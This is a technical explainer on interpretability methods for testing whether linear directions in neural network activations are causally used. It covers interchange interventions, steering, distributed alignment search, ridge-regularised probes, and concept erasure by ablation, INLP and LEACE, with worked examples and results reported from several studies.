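Counting changed answers misses effects that are too small to change the answer. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the effect with the natural difference between classes instead. They steered language models to treat false statements as true. Let $D$ be the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. Their *normalised indirect effect* is

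$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}} .$$

It is 0 if steering does nothing, and 1 if the model accepts the steered false statements as confidently as real true ones.

To choose where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark ran the model on a true statement, that Toronto is in Canada, and on a false one with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". They then copied the whole activation vector from the true run into the false run, one token and layer at a time. The answer shifted when they copied at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or just before the answer. They chose the end of the statement, where the activations can reflect the whole claim but don't yet encode the answer. This search is worth doing first, because changing the activations along a single direction is unlikely to have an effect where replacing the whole vector has none.

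### Keeping the result realistic

An interchange gives the base a coordinate that a real input produced, but the resulting vector may still be unlike any that real inputs produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a class whose activations fill a disc of radius $r$. If the source is the disc's rightmost point and the base is its top point, the vector with the source's horizontal coordinate and the base's vertical one is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. The same problem can arise with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

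Interchanges can produce even more unusual activations when units are correlated. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the class averages were $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. Suppose the base is $(-3, -2)$ and the source is $(3, 2)$, with each unit two standard deviations from its class average. An interchange along unit 1 gives $(3, -2)$. Each value is plausible on its own, but the LDA coordinate $h_1 - 0.9h_2$ is 4.8, which is 8.7 standard deviations above the average for the source's class.

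Grant and colleagues found that three common methods for changing activations, including one that shifts them along a mean difference, moved them further from natural activations than natural activations are from each other. A researcher can measure this distance and choose more similar pairs if it is large. Activations outside the natural range do no harm if later layers ignore the part that is out of range, but the researcher needs to check that too.

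Steering has no source input to limit the size of the shift, so the researcher has to set a limit. The gap between the class averages along the direction is a natural unit for measuring the shift. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as 15, and an effect that appears only at that strength is weak evidence of how the network handles ordinary inputs.

### Comparison directions, dose and side effects

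Random directions are the usual comparison, but they are a weak one for an interchange. In a layer with 4,096 units, a random direction accounts for on average 1/4,096 of the squared length of the difference between two activation vectors, so an interchange along it moves the activation only about 1/64 of the distance between them. A high-variance direction could easily have a larger effect, even if it had nothing to do with the class.

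A stricter comparison uses directions with the same variance as the fitted one. The researcher can build one from two principal components $u_1$ and $u_2$ with variances $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$v = \cos\theta\, u_1 + \sin\theta\, u_2, \qquad \text{variance} = s_1\cos^2\theta + s_2\sin^2\theta .$$

To get a variance of 3 from components with variances 9 and 1, $\cos^2\theta$ must be 0.25, so the direction is $\theta = 60$ degrees from the component with variance 9. Other pairs of components give more comparison directions. The average shift should match too, because inputs from different classes are especially far apart along a class-separating direction. For steering, every direction should get a shift of the same length. Fitting the same estimator to shuffled labels gives another comparison direction, which shows how large an effect the fitting procedure produces without class information.

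Varying the size of the shift shows whether the effect changes as expected. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used seven multiples of the difference of means, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the average change in the logit gap. This change is exactly linear in the multiple at the last hidden layer but may be a sudden step at earlier layers, so a plot is more informative than the slope of a fitted line. In either case, shifts towards 8 and towards 3 should have opposite effects.

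An intervention can also change more than intended. Researchers can't detect this from an interchange's success rate, because replacing the entire activation vector always produces the source's output. Fabien points out that a direction carrying every property of the input would score 100% on any one of them. He therefore tested gender directions on sentences about American politics and on simple facts, where they should have had no effect. The equivalent test for a direction that separates 3s from 8s is to check the logits for the other digits and the network's accuracy on 1s and 7s.

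### Distributed alignment search

Difference of means, LDA and the other estimators described so far fit a direction to activations and labels. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) fits a direction to the results of interventions instead. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains DAS with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. The hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The input $(0, 1)$ gives the activations $(-0.34, 0.94)$, and $(1, 1)$ gives $(0.60, 1.28)$.

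Suppose a researcher wants to use an interchange to change the first input from 0 to 1, with $(0,1)$ as the base and $(1,1)$ as the source. Replacing only unit 1 gives activations of $(0.60, 0.94)$, which add up to 1.54, so the answer remains "false". An interchange along $v = (0.94, 0.34)$ gives $(0.60, 1.28)$, and the answer becomes "true". This works because the coordinate along $v$ equals the first input, which no single unit represents by itself.

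DAS finds such a direction by gradient descent. With one direction and $N$ pairs, it minimises

$$L(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ell\Big(f\big(h_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v\big),\; t\Big) ,$$

where $h_{\text{base}}$, $h_{\text{source}}$ and $t$ belong to pair $k$. Here $f$ is the rest of the network with its weights frozen, $t$ is the output the researcher predicted for that pair, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch. The full method learns a rotation of the whole space and can swap several coordinates at once. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended it to learn how many coordinates to swap. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interchanges that produce the predicted output.

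The score should be computed on new pairs, because a high score on the training pairs is no more surprising than a probe's high accuracy on its own training data. At the last hidden layer, the score is uninformative even on new pairs, because the formula for the logits implies that an interchange along $w_8 - w_3$ always gives the base exactly the source's logit gap between 8 and 3. In earlier layers, DAS is a useful reference for judging directions from estimators that don't use the network's output.

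### Why least squares favours quiet directions

Emneby and colleagues used DAS as this kind of reference. They compared its directions with those from ordinary least squares and from *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights. To explain why the penalty matters, they start with the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset.

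Let $z_j$ be input $j$'s coordinate along one component and $f_j$ the target, such as a birth year, both with their averages subtracted. Because the components are uncorrelated, the regression splits into a separate problem for each. The weight $w$ on this component minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\big(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\big) = \sum_j z_j f_j$. Dividing by $n$ turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

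$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, f)}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n} ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the component. Ordinary least squares is the case $\lambda = 0$.

Now suppose the component has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample, the covariance still won't be exactly zero. Its typical size is $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation, so noise alone gives a least-squares weight of about

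$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} .$$

This weight is larger for components that vary less. With 8,000 inputs and a target of variance 1, it is about 0.011 for a component with standard deviation 1 and about 11 for one with standard deviation 0.001. A ridge penalty of 10,000 adds 1.25 to the denominator, which reduces these weights to about 0.005 and 0.000009, respectively.

The large weight hardly affects the probe's predictions, because a weight of 11 on a component of about 0.001 changes them by only 0.011. But it can make an intervention fail. Suppose the network uses another component, with standard deviation 1, and the probe correctly gives it a weight of 0.5. The small component still has 99.8% of the probe's squared weight, so the probe's direction lies almost entirely along it. If base and source differ by 2 on the component the network uses, an interchange along the probe's direction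 changes that component by only about 0.004. The output therefore barely changes, even though the probe's predictions depend mostly on that component.

Steering can fail in the same way. The smallest shift that raises this probe's prediction by 1 moves the used component by 0.004 and the quiet component by 0.09, about 90 times the quiet component's standard deviation. The steering would appear to have worked if we checked only the probe's predictions.

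### Hidden states and birth years

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. One is a small transformer that other researchers had trained to predict the next symbol from a process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends only on the *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Both the belief state and the correct output for any belief can be calculated exactly. The dataset contains every sequence of one to eight symbols, so sampling noise can't explain the results. Emneby and colleagues steered this network's activations so that the probe would predict a chosen belief, then measured how far the network's output was from the correct output for that belief.

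The other network is Llama-2-7B. The prompts had the form "[name] was born in 19", for 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The directions came from the 4,096 activations at layer 8 on the last token of the name. Emneby and colleagues replaced the coordinates of one person (the base) with those of another (the source). They then converted the model's probabilities for the next digit into an expected decade from 0 to 9. If the base was born in the 1920s and the source in the 1980s, the expected decade should move from 2 to 8. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the expected decade and the source's decade.

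| Testbed | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Hidden states | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Hidden states | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth years | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Birth years | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
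| Birth years | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On both testbeds, least squares predicted the target best on the data it was fitted to, but interventions along its directions had almost no effect. For birth years, intervening along the least-squares direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as no intervention, while ridge and DAS roughly halved that loss. The DAS direction decoded birth years poorly, leaving 69% of their variance unexplained, but it had the lowest intervention loss.

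Testing the probes on new data revealed the problem in Llama but not in the small transformer. In Llama, after an 80/20 split, the least-squares probe for birth years had a loss of 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on new people, while the ridge probe's loss barely rose, from 0.27 to 0.28. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe still predicted beliefs on new symbol sequences with about a tenth of the ridge probe's error (0.00043 against 0.0049), yet steering with it still had no effect. Held-out accuracy is therefore not enough even to choose between two probes.

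The probes' weights fit the explanation. In Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero, the range expected from noise. Emneby and colleagues also checked whether components that do nothing alone have an effect in combination. They used DAS to search among the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights and found no direction that changed the output. These components hold only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the search doesn't rule out an effective combination elsewhere. In the small transformer, a similar search covered over 99.9% of the squared weight and also found no such direction.

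In that transformer, one component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounted for 91.5% of the squared weight. Its standard deviation, about $10^{-9}$, is small enough to be rounding error, so a fit that discarded such components might have done better without any ridge penalty.

As the ridge penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance with the target, so a component that varies a lot but is unrelated to the target gets no weight. High variance alone therefore doesn't explain the ridge result. Llama's top component has a variance of 25,570, but the best ridge direction, with a variance of 3.8, puts little weight on it.

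When the target is a two-class label, the ridge penalty acts like shrinkage in LDA, so $\lambda$ sets where the direction falls between the LDA direction and the difference of means. For birth years, the intervention loss was lowest at an intermediate penalty, which suggests trying a few intermediate directions as well as the difference of means. But Emneby and colleagues tested only continuous targets and left logistic regression for future work.

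Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by its effect in interventions. Their evidence comes from a workshop paper that tested one language model, and the main comparisons used no separate test data. They chose the best of about a dozen ridge probes by its intervention loss and then reported that same loss, which makes the probe look slightly better than it is.

The drop from 13.7 to 7.1 could also have occurred if the intervention made the model always give the average decade. If the model is accurate and the base and source are unrelated, the squared distance between their decades is on average twice the variance of the decades. Always giving the average decade would reduce the loss to the variance, which is about half. To rule this out, a researcher can keep the base fixed, vary the source, and check that the output follows the source. This explanation doesn't fit the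 result for the small transformer, because ridge reduced its intervention loss by a factor of about 100.

### Truth and gender directions

In earlier comparisons in language models, the difference of means did better than ordinary probes. Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to several sets of true and false statements in Llama-2 models, then tested all of them on statements about Spanish words, such as "fruta" means "goat". The table gives the normalised indirect effect of steering false statements towards true.

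| Statements used for the fit | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference of means, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Difference of means, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Locations of cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
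| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy didn't reveal these differences. The advantage was large in the 13-billion-parameter model and mostly small in the 70-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, logistic regression was slightly better at steering true statements towards false with both sets of city statements.

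Part of the advantage may come from the size of the shift. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, the shift would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with weights $w$, this shift is

$$\frac{w\cdot\Delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w ,$$

which is the projection of the mean difference $\Delta$ onto $w$. Its length is $\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two. If that angle is 80 degrees, the probe's shift is only 17% as long as the difference of means. Testing both directions at several equal lengths would show how much of the effect comes from the direction itself.

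The last row of the table shows why successful steering may not mean that a direction represents truth. That direction came from text with likely or unlikely endings and no true or false statements. Probes fitted to this text did worse than chance on some sets of statements, yet the difference of means steered the answers about the Spanish words well. In those statements, truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95, so steering towards "likely" would look much like steering towards "true". The test needs statements for which truth and likelihood differ, such as negated ones.

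Fabien's experiments on GPT-J compared ordinary probes with a direction trained on interventions, using a method close to DAS with one direction. The training minimised the difference between the model's output after an interchange and its output on the source sentence. This direction also worked on sentences harder than the training ones, and even on French. The probe directions did almost as badly as the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". Finding the direction whose removal best prevents linear classification worked almost as well as training on interventions, though the results varied between runs.

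Fabien later added a correction saying he was less confident in the intervention-trained direction. The direction worked much less well on ordinary web text with the names and pronouns swapped, whereas removing the difference of means still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also failed to reduce bias consistently on standard benchmarks. Overfitting seems a likely explanation, since the original training data came from only five sentence patterns, and a direction trained on interventions can depend on accidental features of its training pairs just as a probe can.

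These older results are still a reason to try the difference of means first. However, later results from Emneby and colleagues suggest that a regression probe may fail because its penalty is too small, and that regression can find a direction close to the one DAS finds. The difference of means has also turned out to be less reliable than its average effect suggests.

### Steering that moves the wrong way

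*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* steered Llama 2-7B-Chat along the difference of means for 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. It computed each direction from 250 pairs of prompts and tested it on 500 new prompts. On average, steering made the desired answer more likely relative to the alternative, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the prompts. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

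An average can therefore hide much of what a direction does. Suppose the output is $s \cdot c$, where $c$ is the coordinate along the direction and $s$ is $+1$ for half the inputs and $-1$ for the other half. Raising $c$ by a fixed amount doesn't change the average output, although the output depends on $c$ for every input. So steering with no average effect doesn't prove that later layers ignore the direction. It helps to also report the average absolute change and the share of inputs whose output moves the wrong way.

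Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose two classes were well separated along the difference of means. The thesis measures separation as the distance between the projected class averages divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. This is the square root of Fisher's ratio along that direction. The thesis concludes that separation predicts reliable steering whichever linear projection is used to measure it.

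The evidence from LDA doesn't support such a broad conclusion. LDA separated the classes completely even for behaviours that steered badly, but this result comes from the same 1,000 activation vectors that LDA was fitted to. The layer has 4,096 units, so Cover's theorem guarantees that these vectors can be separated under any labels. Across the 36 behaviours, the correlation between separation along the LDA direction and separation along the difference of means wasn't statistically significant.

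Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem either. Some pairs of the resulting directions had cosines as low as 0.07, but the directions mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. This suggests that for some behaviours no single shift works across inputs, though the thesis tested only one model and one way of fitting the direction.

### Counting shapes in a vision transformer

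Some directions separate the classes but have no effect on the network's output, while some activations have a strong effect even though a probe recovers little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports both cases in one 12-layer vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and computes an activation vector for each. It also computes an extra vector, the CLS token, which collects information from the patches and feeds the classifier. Huang and Chang trained their transformer to count between one and ten black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images.

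They replaced whole activation vectors, one token and one layer at a time, so their results concern locations in the network and not single directions. In the main example, one image contains shapes A and B and another contains only A. The network answers 2 for the first image and 1 for the second. The effect of copying a vector between the two runs depended on the layer:

| Vector copied | Where copying changed the answer to the source's count | What a linear probe recovered |
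|---|---|---|
| Patch with shape B, or the empty patch in its place | Early layers | Little about the total count |
| Patch with shape A, present in both images | Middle layers | A weak trace of the total in the middle layers, over 90% accuracy in the last ones |
| CLS token | Last layers | Over 90% accuracy from the middle layers on |

The most surprising results are for shape A, which is in both images. Copying its vector from the two-shape image made the network answer 2 for the one-shape image. The vector for A must therefore contain information about the rest of the image by the middle layers. In the last layers, a probe could predict the total from that vector with over 90% accuracy, but copying it no longer changed the answer.

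In the last layer, copying a patch should have no effect if the classifier takes only the CLS token, because the patch's vector has no path to the output after the final attention step, however much information it contains. But in an example with four shapes, the effect disappeared earlier. Copying one patch changed the answer at layers 6 to 8 and had no effect at layers 9 to 11 (counting from 0). Huang and Chang suggest that by then the CLS token had already collected the relevant information from the patches.

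The CLS token showed the same mismatch in the middle layers, where it predicted the count accurately but copying it had no effect. A plausible reason, which Huang and Chang call preliminary, is that later layers were still adding information from the original image's patches, which could override the copied count. An interchange at one location can therefore have no effect even though the network normally uses the information there.

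When Huang and Chang copied a patch from an image with three shapes into an image with one in the middle layers, the answer changed to 2 but never to 3, the count in the source image. They report similar patterns across 20 pairs of images.

The probe scores may also understate what the middle layers contain. The probes could easily overfit because there were only 750 training images for 768 activations. They also had to predict the exact count out of ten, while copying activations only had to make the network favour 2 over 1. More images and a probe trained only to distinguish 1 from 2 might have recovered more.

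*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a single direction in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images. Shifting activations along a difference-of-means direction at layer 8 had an effect 38 standard deviations above the average for equally long shifts along 100 other directions. Yet the direction separated navigation prompts from Boolean logic prompts with only 54% accuracy. Random directions averaged 82.5%, because the two tasks' prompts use such different words that almost any direction separates them. The difference is within the spread of the random directions, so it doesn't show that this direction was unusually bad at separating the tasks. But ranking directions by separation accuracy would have placed it below most random ones.

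## Removing the direction and checking what is left

Interchange and steering test whether the output depends on a direction, but researchers often use ablation to test whether the network needs the class information. They remove the direction a probe found, run the rest of the network and measure the drop in accuracy. Removing one direction often leaves the class information in the layer. When it does, researchers can't infer from a large drop that the network needed the information, or from no drop that it didn't.

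### One direction out of two

In the earlier example with correlated noise, the class averages were $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the LDA direction $(1, -0.9)$ gave an error of 1.1%. Removing the component along this direction leaves one dimension, along $(0.9, 1)$. The coordinate $0.9h_1 + h_2$ has class averages of $-0.9$ and $0.9$ and a variance within each class of

$$0.81 + 1 + 2(0.9)(0.9) = 3.43 ,$$

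which is a standard deviation of 1.85. Each average is therefore 0.49 standard deviations from the midpoint, and the best classifier has an error of 31%. Removing the mean difference $(1, 0)$ instead sets unit 1 to zero. Unit 2 has the same distribution in both classes, so the error is 50%.

Suppose the output layer classifies inputs by the sign of $h_1 - 0.9h_2$. Both ablations reduce its accuracy to chance. The first makes the readout zero for every input, and the second leaves $-0.9h_2$, which is pure noise. After the first ablation, however, a different readout could still classify 69% of inputs correctly.

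An ablation that causes no loss is equally hard to interpret, because it may have removed only an unused copy of the class label, as in the two-copy layer $h = (y, y)$.

### Running the ablation

The standard formula sets the coordinate along $v$ to zero. If ordinary inputs have coordinates around 10, zero is an unusual value, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Setting the coordinate to its average avoids this:

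$$h' = h - \big[v\cdot(h - \mu)\big]\,v ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation vector over all inputs. A useful score is the *relative loss*,

$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}} .$$

For a two-class task, a fall from 98% to 74% is a relative loss of 0.5.

Random directions with the same variance as the fitted one are again a stricter comparison than unmatched ones. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. Removing one of these never lowered performance by more than 0.004 on average, so where removing the probe's direction did lower performance, the amount of variance removed didn't explain the drop.

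Jiang also describes three mistakes that can make the loss meaningless:

- **Using weights from rescaled units.** Many probes divide each unit by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ before the fit. A weight $w_i$ on the rescaled unit is a weight of $w_i/\sigma_i$ on the original one, so units that barely vary get large weights. In the pretrained Mamba model on one task, the resulting direction varied no more than a random one, and ablating it could hardly have had an effect.
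- **Probing one set of activations and changing another.** Some software returns a layer's output before a normalisation step in one place and after it in another. The probe and the ablation must use the same numbers.
- **Picking the best layer among ties.** Several layers may reach 100% probe accuracy. In one small network, the choice between two tied layers changed the relative loss from about 0.13 to zero.

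The loss must also be computed from the network's own output. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) fitted probes to a vision transformer to predict how far away each patch of an image was. Removing a probe's direction raised that same probe's error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer, while removing random directions mostly had little effect. But without its direction the probe has to fail, because it predicts the same depth, its constant term, for every patch. The size of the increase then depends on how far this constant is from typical depths, so it doesn't measure how concentrated the depth information is, although Sanghavi suggests it does.

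### Refitting the probe

To find out whether an ablation removed the class, a researcher can fit a new probe to the ablated activations and test it on held-out inputs. Jiang did this in networks trained on three tasks:

- **Parity:** after each symbol in a string of 0s and 1s, report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- **Permutations:** each symbol stands for one of two rearrangements of three objects. Report which of the six possible arrangements has resulted.
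- **Dyck:** after each symbol in a string of brackets, report how many brackets are open, up to ten.

He trained five kinds of network, each with four layers of 128 units: a transformer, two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which update a running state instead of using attention. He used four random seeds for each and trained 60 networks in total. He also fine-tuned pretrained language models, mainly Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which both have 768 units per layer.

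Across the 60 networks, 58 of the refitted probes were within 0.02 of the original accuracy, and only one was substantially less accurate. In the transformer's first layer on Dyck, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. In Mamba's last layer on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988.

The networks' own accuracy losses varied much more. On Dyck, removing the direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by close to a third. On Parity and permutations, Jiang reports losses of at most 4.9%, but an appendix gives Parity losses of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. Either way, the size of the loss didn't indicate whether the class information was gone.

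Refitting also succeeded after he removed every dimension the probe used, of which there are at most $K-1$ for $K$ classes. In the two-unit example, $K-1$ is one, and the probe uses only the LDA direction. Removing that direction still leaves the 31% classifier.

### Removing directions until no probe works

*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), repeats the removal:

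1. Fit a linear classifier to the activations.
2. Remove the direction, or directions, that it reads.
3. Fit a new classifier to what remains.
4. Stop when no new classifier does better than chance.

In the two-unit example, INLP with an LDA probe first removes $(1, -0.9)$ and then $(0.9, 1)$. It deletes the entire layer, although removing $(1, 0)$ would have been enough.

*Amnesic Probing* used INLP to remove properties from a running language model. Jiang did the same with the classes in his three tasks, usually at the first layer where a probe could identify the class almost as well as at any other layer. He removed up to 100 directions in the small networks and up to 256 in the pretrained ones, and compared the resulting loss with the loss from removing a random subspace of the same dimension. The table shows averages over four seeds.

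| Network and task | Directions removed | Accuracy of a new probe | Relative loss | Relative loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, Parity | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Small Mamba, Parity | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Small transformer, permutations | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Small transformer, Dyck | 100 | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 140 | 0.538 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
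| Mamba-130M, Parity | 255 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, Dyck | 256 | 0.420 | 0.918 | 0.418 |
| Mamba-130M, Dyck | 256 | 0.492 | 0.713 | 0.103 |

On Parity, the pretrained models had relative losses of 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces. Jiang concludes that representations that seemed unimportant when only one direction was ablated account for most of the performance on the task.

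That conclusion is not very surprising, because nearly all the small networks were tested at their last layer on Parity and permutations. Only a normalisation step and a linear output layer follow it, so if no linear readout of the last layer works, the output layer is unlikely to work either. On Parity, the pretrained models were also tested at or near their last layers.

Dyck is a better test because the class is readable earlier, but removing 100 of 128 dimensions at random was also very harmful there. The comparison is clearer with 32 directions. Removing them at the small transformer's first layer led to a loss of 0.83, while removing a random subspace led to a loss of only 0.04.

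The erasure was also often incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, and Jiang treats the losses for the other 12 as lower bounds on those a full erasure would cause. On Dyck, the stopping rule may be part of the reason. Jiang gives chance as 9.1%, because there are eleven possible answers, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored 24%, since some depths are more common than others. A probe could therefore stay above 9.1% even after a perfect erasure.

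Results varied widely between seeds. The standard deviation of the loss on Parity was 0.35 for Pythia-160M and 0.40 for the small Mamba network. One small Mamba network lost nothing, although INLP had removed 23 directions and brought a new probe's accuracy down to 51.4%. The output layer evidently still received information about the class that the probe couldn't detect.

### Making the class averages equal

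INLP removes whatever each probe happens to find. *R-LACE* looks for the best subspace of a chosen size $k$ directly. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes it as a game between a probe $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that removes $k$ dimensions:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n} \ell\big(y_n,\; \theta\cdot P h_n\big) .$$

Training adjusts the probe to lower the loss $\ell$ and the projection to raise it. The pseudocode in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) alternates between gradient steps for the two, then rounds the result to an exact projection. With $k = 1$, the best projection in the two-unit example removes the mean difference, because the probe then has nothing it can use to tell the classes apart.

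Without a search, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) removes the class information available to linear predictors. It relies on a theorem in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same average activation vector.

One half of the proof takes only a few lines. Let the predictor be $b + Wh$ and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ be convex in the prediction. By Jensen's inequality, averaging the predictions within a class can't raise the loss, so

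$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b + Wh,\, y)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b + W\mu_y,\, y)\big] .$$

If every class average $\mu_y$ equals the overall average $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss of the constant prediction $b + W\mu$. Conversely, suppose a constant prediction is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy. Then the derivative of the loss with respect to $W$ is zero at $W = 0$, so the class averages are equal.

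Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE chooses the affine one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. For two classes with mean difference $\Delta$, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma_h^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma_h^{-1}\Delta}\;\Delta ,$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance over all inputs. The fraction is a coordinate along the LDA reading vector, and the change is along the writing vector $\Delta$. In the two-unit example, the result is

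$$h' = (0.9h_2,\; h_2) .$$

LEACE replaces unit 1 with the best linear guess of its value from unit 2, which contains noise but no class information. This makes the class averages equal, with an average squared change of 1.19. Setting unit 1 to zero also makes them equal, but the average squared change is 2.

The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for 90% of class A inputs and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of class B inputs and 9 for the rest. Its average is zero in both classes, so logistic regression gives it no weight. But a threshold at zero classifies 90% of inputs correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks an input from one class above an input from the other. Here, the coordinate ranks 81% of such pairs correctly.

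A later layer can also make the classes readable again. For example, dividing each coordinate by its absolute value turns the class averages into 0.8 and −0.8. A similar effect in the final normalisation step could explain why the Mamba network lost nothing. Alternatively, its output layer might use an accurate readout that the probe's training doesn't favour.

Erasing nonlinear information as well is much harder. *LEACE* reports that methods designed to defeat one kind of nonlinear predictor haven't protected well against others. It conjectures that no general method can erase nonlinear information without damaging the activations, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

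### Would removing fewer directions be a better test?

Removing the span of the differences between class averages is enough to make the averages equal. With $K$ classes, this span has at most $K-1$ dimensions. It has one dimension for Parity, five for permutations and ten for Dyck. For Parity, INLP removed between 66 and 100 dimensions on average in the small networks and up to 256 in the pretrained ones.

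Jiang's own removal of $K-1$ dimensions doesn't contradict this, because he removed the directions the probe used, not the differences between class averages. The two sets of directions differ whenever the noise is correlated.

Experiments on BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, support removing less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* compared INLP with LEACE and with *mean projection*, which removes the differences between class averages. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly in this test.

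| Property removed | Method | Directions | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech, 12 classes | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech, 45 classes | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
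| Grammatical role, 41 classes | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

For fine part of speech and grammatical role, INLP did less damage than the same number of random projections, so its large losses can't be attributed to removing the property. Many of INLP's directions overlap, but they still removed more than half of the layer's dimensions for these two properties in a version of the test that hid the word to be predicted. Mean projection and LEACE did far more damage than their random controls, and after either one, probes did about as well as always guessing the most common class. For coarse part of speech, all three methods did more damage than random projections, but INLP made the property seem several times as important as LEACE did.

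These figures come from single runs. Adding the correct labels back to the activations raised word accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, and to between 87% and 97% after INLP. This suggests that INLP had removed useful information besides the labels. But 97% is above the original accuracy, so the correct labels also gave the model information it didn't have before.

Earlier results on gender in word vectors support the same conclusion. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one mean projection prevented linear prediction of gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less, though INLP scored better on one measure of bias.

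The choice of method can change which layer seems important. When *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, the largest drop came at layer 11. With INLP, which removed 360 dimensions instead of 17, the largest drop came at layer 6.

Removing the span of the mean differences is therefore the better first test, but it has limits of its own:

- It also removes any other property that varies with the class, such as stroke thickness.
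- A few extreme activations can shift a class average and spoil the direction.
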